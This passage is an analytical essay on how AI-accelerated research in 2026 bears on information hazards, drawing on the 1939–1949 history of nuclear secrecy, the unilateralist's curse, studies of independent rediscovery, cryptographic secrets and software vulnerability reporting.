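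An antidote that AI discovers in the same week as the danger may still need years of trials, which weakens the case in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* for making many discoveries at once.

### Mathematics in 2026

MacAskill and Moorhouse expected mathematics to be among the fields that speed up most, because it needs no laboratory. The evidence of acceleration is also strongest there, although the first prominent claim was wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems replied that the model had only found published solutions he had missed.

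Claims made in 2026 have been much harder to dismiss. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results on long-standing problems. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, cites the company's claim that each result cost less than $2,000 at the prices it charged for a public model. He adds that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

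In September OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the company denied this. If the allegation were true, the 88 hours would be weaker evidence of how quickly AI can solve such a problem on its own.

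OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes proof both as an ordinary paper and in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Even after that check, people need to confirm that the code proves the same thing as the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the two. Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution.

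On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, and the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. It produced roughly one group of results for every eleven problems, although a group can contain several papers and this ratio is not an exact success rate.

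Checking has gone more slowly. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious. Other mathematicians found some of the writing nearly unreadable.

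A later result shows the same imbalance. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis, which is half of another famous prize problem. Five outside physicists spent about two weeks confirming that the roughly million-line Lean code addressed the right question. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they accepted the result on 10 November but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

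That proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s." His comment supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's view that a shortage of skilled researchers holds some fields back. Witten also thinks a solution to the other half of the problem is still far off, because nobody has laid comparable groundwork for it.

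Few of these theorems could hurt anyone, but mathematics also protects communications and money. Willison notes that shortly before OpenAI's ten results, Anthropic used Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses, spending about $100,000 on computing. A machine can find such a weakness quickly, but replacing the affected software can depend on thousands of organisations.

Faster research may also make researchers less open. In a passage Willison quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao warned in September that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve it first. He feared that researchers would stop sharing promising ideas.

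### Laboratories and AI companies

The evidence from biology is thinner. In September Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude had found an unusual set of enzymes in viral DNA "with only high-level direction from our scientists." The repeating DNA next to the enzymes resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's scientists asked for interesting new examples of one type of enzyme, and 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a large DNA database. They picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. Anthropic says the same analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If it would have taken three weeks, the agents were 24 times faster.

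Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that his team had been studying the enzymes for four years. He had used Claude extensively, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with the model. If his data played no part, the agents took a day to reach a finding that his team had also made, though the team was presumably doing much more than searching a database. The episode is weak evidence that AI can make discoveries by itself if the agents did draw on his data.

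Either way, only the search became faster. Human scientists do all the work in Anthropic's laboratory, and when the company announced the finding, nobody knew what the enzymes do. Similarly, in the chemistry project that joined Gemini to Molecule.one's robots, the proposal took three days and the experiments took most of a month. These are only two cases, and better robots may change this pattern, but both fit the assumption that design speeds up before testing does.

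The remaining evidence comes from AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. If the 26 per cent had taken up 26 per cent of research time, and AI now did it instantly while everything else went on as before, research would be only about 1.35 times faster. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people must check what it produces. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

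They conclude that AI has not yet sped up its own development enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They base this on an economic analysis by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who define the threshold as the point where AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. Outsiders cannot easily check how close it is, because estimating r properly requires knowing how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and the companies hold most of that information.

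## How dangerous knowledge gets out

Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers learn the same thing. Attackers may read it in a journal, hear it from a talkative insider or steal it. They may also guess from researchers' unusual silence that there is something to find, or hear that somebody has succeeded. Knowledge of the atomic bomb escaped in all these ways between 1939 and 1949.

### What can escape

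In the paper that defined information hazards, Bostrom sorts them partly by what the recipient receives. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using a fission chain reaction to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. If a government talks mostly about defending against viruses, an enemy may conclude that viruses make promising weapons. A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy, as when a young person imitates a bad role model or a firm copies a rival's organisation.

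Locking up documents protects data, but it does much less to contain an idea that fits in one sentence. It can also create an attention hazard, because an enemy who notices the locks may infer that the contents are valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, the memoir of the British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom calls it a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

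### The failed pact of 1939

*Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on the physicists' papers and interviews, traces Leo Szilard's attempts to keep the chain reaction secret. Szilard first patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to make the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the reactions he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

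News that uranium nuclei could split reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction was possible only if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would work and take precautions.

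On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and suggesting that physicists might have to stop publishing on it. But he said the letter was only meant to explain a telegram he might send some weeks later. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own work on fission, but not secrecy. No telegram came, and in March Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

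The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the papers. Fermi thought publication was a basic duty of science, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to wait. When he learned of the French paper, he felt there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the crucial number of neutrons released by each fission.

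At the end of March Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a fuller plan to Halban. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that they could later prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a Washington group working on neutrons promised support, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the effort. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts.

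The French refused, and Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle. So far as he knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were proposing the pact, and he doubted that everyone would keep to it. If someone else published first, his team might lose the credit it needed to raise money for work on nuclear power. The team also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

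In a February leak, the American news agency Science Service had reported that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium. These neutrons could not sustain a chain reaction, but a second release wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the American one. The French concluded that the important facts were already public and replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late.

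On 22 April 1939, Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Germany, scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office about the paper. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. The historian Spencer Weart says that Leo Szilard's effort to keep such results secret came "within an inch of success". That may overstate how close it came, since the press was already speculating about explosive chain reactions and the plan depended on several laboratories keeping quiet for years.

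### How American physicists censored themselves

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but American scientists kept publishing. Szilard withheld one of his papers and asked the government to act. An admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard also proposed paying young physicists who gave up publications, because not publishing would hurt them more than it would hurt established scientists.

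The most consequential secret may have been a measurement that Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson made in 1940, which showed that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the number, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

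In another paper, Louis Turner at Princeton predicted that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium. He did not realize that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard told Turner that a paper of his own was secret, implying that there was an official policy, and Turner delayed publication.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the first step of the process that Turner had predicted, without realizing what it had to do with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist on a National Research Council committee, then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would show sensitive papers to a few researchers and publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks, well before the United States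 entered the war, he had stopped American physicists from publishing anything sensitive about fission.

The effect on Germany is hard to judge. *New report* (2015), a summary of a study of Szilard by the AI safety institute MIRI, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. It adds that the delay may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway recalls that when Germany's armaments minister asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what a bomb project would need, Heisenberg named such a small sum that the minister thought the scientists were not serious.

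### How the secret reached Moscow

Some of the knowledge behind the atomic bomb was already in print. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England, published a way to calculate how much uranium an explosive chain reaction requires, though he had wondered whether he should publish it. He and Otto Frisch used the method to show the British government that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had assumed. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the same paper for their own calculation. In February 1941 V.A. Maslov argued from recent papers, most of them foreign, that a chain reaction in uranium was possible (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941).

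The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover a new type of fission in 1940, searched the journals. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. Breit's censorship had kept the details from him, but he correctly concluded from the missing papers that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he urged Stalin to start a Soviet one.

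Flerov's letter probably would not have made a difference by itself, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Soviet spies had already obtained the Maud Report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the report reached Moscow in October 1941, when German armies were approaching the city, and that nobody acted on it. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. Flerov had nevertheless worked out a closely guarded wartime secret by reading journals.

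The most useful spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. By June 1945 he had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design. Khariton's team still had to check everything, because they could not be sure Fuchs was reliable. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, could not tell most of his scientists where the information came from. Many thought another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

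Holloway estimated, in a figure Bostrom cites, that the Soviet bomb would have taken a year or two longer without spies, which would put the first test in 1950 or 1951 instead of August 1949. This is not an estimate of the delay under complete secrecy, because Soviet scientists would still have had the published physics, the Smyth Report (an official American account of the project) and the news of Hiroshima. Access to materials also affected the timing. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which a Soviet team found in Germany in 1945, had saved a year in building the first reactor.

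Americans mostly expected the secret to last longer. According to the National Security Archive, CIA estimates in 1948 and 1949 put the most probable date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that the physicist Arthur Compton said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. It also describes a 1946 estimate of about five years, which would have been roughly right if the Soviets had had no spies.

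Stolen knowledge can also mislead. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, writes that Fuchs's reports on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb did not lead to a workable design, and that Soviet scientists pursued one of those ideas until early 1954. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953, came from Andrei Sakharov, whose group had not seen Fuchs's reports. But Holloway also writes that American work set much of the direction and pace of the Soviet programme.

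News of American weapons sometimes persuaded Soviet leaders to pay for their own, even though it taught Soviet scientists little about how to build them. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned the bomb into a crash programme, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, many of them uranium miners. In the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Beria did nothing until President Truman announced an American programme early in 1950. Stalin signed the necessary decrees within a month.

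The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort, which is the same effect produced more easily. If automated research systems can fill in the missing details, the difference between an idea hazard and a data hazard shrinks, and a bare announcement reveals more.

### Szilard's dilemma

Few people will keep a discovery secret without being given a reason, but explaining the danger spreads knowledge of it. Szilard faced both problems. McMillan and Abelson published a step towards plutonium because they did not see the danger. To warn Joliot-Curie, Szilard had to mention the idea of a bomb in a letter. This did little harm, since the French were already studying fission, but someone who had never considered a bomb might have learned a great deal from the letter.

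Explaining the danger was not enough in 1939, because Szilard had no authority and the French did not expect others to cooperate. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Turner agreed to wait without a full explanation because he thought a policy existed.

Breit's committee turned this into a procedure. Editors only had to recognize that a paper was about fission, and the committee judged what danger it might pose. Researchers also kept their claim to a discovery, which removed one of Joliot-Curie's objections. Such a procedure works best in a small field with few journals, where researchers trust the reviewers. It also helped that France was falling to Germany as Breit wrote his letters. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

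### The unilateralist's curse

A group of well-meaning people may fail to keep a secret even if they all understand the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases in which any one of several agents can take a step that affects everyone. They show that if each agent acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, even if all the agents care only about the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

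Suppose that ten groups know something that should stay secret, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group releases it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. With fifty groups it is about 92 per cent. To keep the risk for ten groups at 5 per cent, each group's chance of error would have to be about half a per cent. The risk is lower if the groups rely on the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, and higher if they reconsider the question every year.

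When any one of several groups can release a finding, the most optimistic group decides whether it gets out. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. The French decision to publish in April 1939 partly fits the pattern. Joliot-Curie's team thought that an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and their judgement settled the matter for everyone. They were also motivated by credit and money, which the model leaves out. Real groups are therefore likely to do worse than the model predicts.

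Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people would be reluctant to act alone when others in the same position disagree. An entry on the EA Forum lists ways to follow this principle, including group decisions, discussion before acting, and a norm of deferring to what others in the group believe or do.

If six of the ten groups had to vote for release before anyone published the secret, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 40 per cent to about 3 in a million. Requiring all ten to agree would be safer still, but it would also block good releases. Suppose publication is the right choice and each group has an 80 per cent chance of recognising this. At least six would agree 97 per cent of the time, but all ten only 11 per cent.

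The historical evidence for the principle of conformity is weak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay arguing against the principle, notes that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. The nuclear case is mixed. Under the principle, Joliot-Curie would have held his paper once the other laboratories had agreed to wait. But Szilard would have dropped the subject of secrecy in January 1939, since Fermi and most other physicists saw no need for it. Breit also acted before he had general agreement.

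Conformity also runs into Szilard's dilemma, because people cannot consult others about a secret without sharing it, and they may not know who else has made the discovery. Rivals who make it independently may never join the discussion. And the principle does not restrain someone like Fuchs, who wanted to pass the secret on.

### The case for openness

Bostrom takes the case for openness seriously. He writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because ignorance has its own dangers and society may still invest too little in knowledge. He cites Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that people with access to secrets gain status from them and so have a personal interest in keeping them. Kantrowitz believed that a country would be militarily stronger if it adopted openness in peacetime, even if its rivals did not.

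Secrecy also lets mistakes survive. Many scientists of the 1930s believed that restricting open criticism would distort science as well as slow it. For example, withholding the American carbon measurement was useful because publishing it could have corrected the German error, but publication would also have helped the British, who went on regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. In the secret American hydrogen bomb programme, theoretical work in 1950 showed that every important point of the original plan was wrong, according to the physicist Hans Bethe. Openness might not have exposed that mistake sooner, but secrecy limited the number of people who could look for it.

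Publication can also alert people who need to prepare. The French paper of April 1939 set scientists to work in Britain as well as in Germany, and British research later helped persuade President Roosevelt to explore a bomb. This gave the Allies a weapon, but nobody had a defence against nuclear explosions. This argument for publishing is stronger for dangers that people can fix, such as a flaw in widely used software, where publication may bring in many more people to repair it. Biologists have argued over how far it applies to virus research.

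A government can sometimes disclose that it has a secret without disclosing the secret. In 1945 the committee that advised Truman on the bomb recommended telling Stalin about the project. Truman told him only that America had an unusually destructive weapon. Stalin already knew about the project, so keeping quiet about it protected very little. Holloway doubts that more candour would have stopped Stalin from building a bomb, but he thinks it might have reduced distrust.

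Bostrom thinks the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness may itself be an information hazard. Norms of seeking and reporting the truth are fragile, and convenient exceptions could wear them away. Szilard's hint to Turner about an official policy was one such exception, and it probably worked because physicists were used to taking one another at their word.

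## Independent rediscovery, and how much delay restraint buys

In early 1939, physicists in Paris and New York found within weeks of each other that fission releases neutrons. Sociologists call it a multiple discovery when two or more people or groups independently discover the same thing. Withholding a dangerous result delays its discovery by others only by the rediscovery time, which is how long somebody else takes to find it. Restraint therefore achieves far more if rediscovery would take thirty years than if it would take a few weeks.

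### The case that discoveries come when they are ripe

Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their claims to the telephone on the same day. In 1922 the social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They argued that once existing knowledge comes close enough to a discovery, several people with the right training will see it.

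In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries made by one scientist would have been made by several if the others had not dropped their projects on learning that a rival had published. Bikard, who studies innovation at the business school INSEAD, writes that "people have the same ideas because they live in the same world." He points to a frontier of knowledge that scientists share across great distances, and to shared ways of seeing problems.

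Bostrom's technological completion conjecture extends the idea to all future technology. He conjectures that unless research effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture covers only what humanity will eventually obtain, not when, so someone could accept it and still believe that one laboratory's silence would delay a particular weapon by fifty years.

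A list of simultaneous discoveries also cannot show how common they are. Critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about when two ideas count as the same, as INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* recounts. Merton's version is hard to test because he can treat any unique discovery as one that others would also have made if they had not been preempted.

### How often it happens

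The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that start from a whole population of discoveries instead of a list of famous ones. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom found that 63 per cent had lost a race to publish at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said it had happened to their current project. If the average project was half finished, Clancy reasons, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. These figures depend on what scientists knew about their rivals' work and how they judged whether a rival's result was the same as theirs.

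Structural biology has better records. Researchers work out the shapes of proteins and usually deposit each finished model in a shared database before they publish, so the database shows when two teams had completed the same work. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that this happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. The database would not show a team that gave up after hearing about a rival.

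Bikard takes two papers to have made the same discovery when later papers repeatedly cite them side by side in the same parentheses. His algorithm found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, which would put the rate of independent rediscovery well below a tenth of a per cent. But the algorithm can only detect a pair if each paper has at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available. Nobody knows how many papers qualify. Clancy calculates that if at least one in a hundred does, the rate is significantly lower than 3 per cent.

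Patents suggest an even lower figure. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first, so the patent office had to investigate when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, equal to about 0.02 per cent of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications. This count misses inventors who searched the records, found the idea taken and never applied. Clancy also estimates, with little confidence, that later applicants reinvent at most 8 per cent of patented inventions within a decade. That figure may include applicants who copied an invention.

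Merton's objection applies to all these counts, since they miss people who stopped work because they knew about a rival. Wars offer a partial answer, because they cut scientists off from one another. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. The topics of the two camps' papers drifted apart each year, though the camps should have gone on finding the same things if discoveries came when they were ripe. Mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague for help, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

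Clancy uses the counts to make a rough forecast. If the chance that someone else will publish an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody else will have published it after 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent, so for most papers rediscovery within two decades is less likely than not.

Important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered because more people look for them. Among proteins, the most popular group attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved collected 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that nobody else has found it after 20 years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that many people could discover the most important ideas, but few could discover the details. He makes an exception for ideas whose importance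 becomes clear only afterwards, since few people were looking for them.

Hazardous knowledge can fall into either group. By 1945 every major government could see that the atomic bomb mattered, so it belonged with the important ideas, and the Soviet Union would probably have built one soon even without spies. A discovery whose danger only its discoverer has noticed is closer to Clancy's exception. Staying silent about it, without explaining why, could delay its rediscovery by decades.

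### How much time one group can buy

Suppose five groups are working towards the same discovery, each with a constant success rate of 10 per cent a year, independent of the others. Their combined rate is 50 per cent a year, so the average wait until one of them succeeds is 1/0.5, or 2 years. If one group abstains, the combined rate falls to 40 per cent and the average wait rises to 2.5 years, a delay of six months.

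In general, with n groups that each have a rate r, the average wait is 1/(nr), and one group's abstention adds

1/((n − 1)r) − 1/(nr) = 1/(n(n − 1)r)

The delay from one group's restraint shrinks roughly with the square of the number of groups and in proportion to their speed. If AI makes every group ten times faster, the first discovery comes after about 73 days on average, and one group's restraint adds about 18 days.

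| Groups at 10 per cent a year | Average wait | Delay if one abstains | Same delay if all work ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| 5 | 2 years | 6 months | 18 days |
| 10 | 1 year | 41 days | 4 days |
| 100 | 37 days | 9 hours | 53 minutes |

Eighteen days is the same proportion of the shorter wait as six months was of the longer one, but protective work such as a vaccine trial may not have become any faster.

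The six months is an average of two outcomes. In four cases out of five, another group would have come first, and abstaining changes nothing. In the fifth, the abstaining group would have come first, and the others need another 2.5 years. A group that has already made the discovery and keeps it secret therefore delays it becoming known by 2.5 years on average, five times as long as a group that decides not to look. But having made the discovery may be a sign that it was easier than it seemed, in which case the others will need less time.

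Groups are rarely equal in practice. If one leading group had a rate of 30 per cent and four others had 5 per cent each, the average wait would again be 2 years, but the leader's withdrawal would add 3 years instead of six months. Restraint by the leader would therefore delay the discovery far more than restraint by any other group.

The constant rate is the weakest assumption. If a discovery is impossible until some missing piece appears and easy afterwards, the rates will be near zero and then jump, and after the jump any one group's restraint will cause little delay. Rates can also fall, as Clancy notes, when a field moves on to other questions. They probably rise when people learn that somebody has succeeded, or even that somebody is trying. Five groups at 10 per cent each is also a busier field than usual. The counts above imply a combined rate of only 2 or 3 per cent a year for a typical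 paper, and at that rate a scientist who drops an idea would delay it by 30 to 50 years.

### Two secrets from cryptography

In cryptography, outsiders publicly rediscovered two well-known results that had first been found in secret, so we can measure how long that took.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found another in 1974. GCHQ kept all three results secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography in the United States, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found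 a method equivalent to Cocks's. Researchers outside GCHQ had reached the idea about six years after Ellis, and the methods two to four years after his colleagues.

Very few people outside governments studied cryptography at the time, yet they found the answer quickly, probably because they needed it. Diffie expected computer networks to connect people who had never met to exchange a key. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, was working independently on the same problem in 1974. GCHQ did not acknowledge its own work until 1997.

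The second secret, differential cryptanalysis, lasted much longer. It is a way of attacking a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ slightly and studying how the differences affect the output. IBM researchers found it in 1974 while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the American government's standard cipher, and the National Security Agency (NSA) already knew of it. IBM strengthened DES against the attack without explaining why, and some outsiders suspected that the NSA had secretly weakened the cipher. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990 and found that DES resisted it far better than several other ciphers did. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed the story in 1994 and explained that IBM had kept quiet because publishing its design principles would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers.

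The 16 years of silence protected DES, whose designers knew which attack to defend against, but did not help designers elsewhere, who went on producing ciphers that the attack could break.

These cases are poor evidence of the rate of rediscovery, because each gives only one waiting time. Under the constant-rate model, a wait of 16 years would be unsurprising whether the yearly rate were 1 per cent or 15 per cent. The cases are also famous because outsiders made the same discovery, and we are unlikely to have heard of an agency's secret that nobody has found again.

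### Flaws in software

Software flaws provide much more data on rediscovery, because companies record who reported each one and when. The rate of rediscovery also matters to governments, because an agency that finds a flaw can either tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep it for spying. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose.

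Two studies in 2017 tried to measure the risk of rediscovery. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND studied a private collection of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. According to CyberScoop, others had found 0.87 per cent of them after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years. At a constant 5.7 per cent a year, the figure after 14 years would have been 56 per cent. The gap suggests that others find the easy flaws early and that the remaining ones are harder to find.

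In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in products such as the Chrome browser and the Android operating system. They counted a rediscovery whenever two different parties reported the same flaw. The rediscovery rate was 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. An earlier version of the study gave higher figures for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates generated by Google's own testing system as independent reports.

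The 5.7 and 12.7 per cent figures measure different things, though people often compare them as if both were yearly rates of the same thing. RAND's 5.7 per cent covers flaws from a private stock that later became public, so it leaves out any flaw that two spy agencies both held in secret. Herr and colleagues' 12.7 per cent is the share of reported flaws that a second party also reported, in products that many paid bug hunters examine. People have little reason to report a flaw after the software's maker has fixed it, which may be why more than 60 per cent of the Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month. Studying popular software raises the Herr figure, while the short period of observation lowers it.

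The two teams' figures supported different policies. A low rediscovery rate favours keeping flaws secret. Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery was as common as his team had found, agencies should keep fewer of them secret or examine each decision more aggressively.

Both studies predate AI systems that look for flaws. In the preprint *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), from the American standards institute NIST and two universities, found that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Severe flaws that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code turned up several times more often than before. In June, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to an Epoch AI count in The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting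 for bugs*.

Maintainers also began to receive reports of the same flaw from several people. People who find a flaw usually keep it secret for a period, often 90 days, so that the maker can prepare a fix. Lbath and colleagues point out that this custom assumes discovery is scarce. In April 2026 Lang (2026), a cryptography engineer at the software company Red Hat, told a security mailing list that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issue within that period. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, replied that his project was seeing duplicates within a few days. Douglas Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once.

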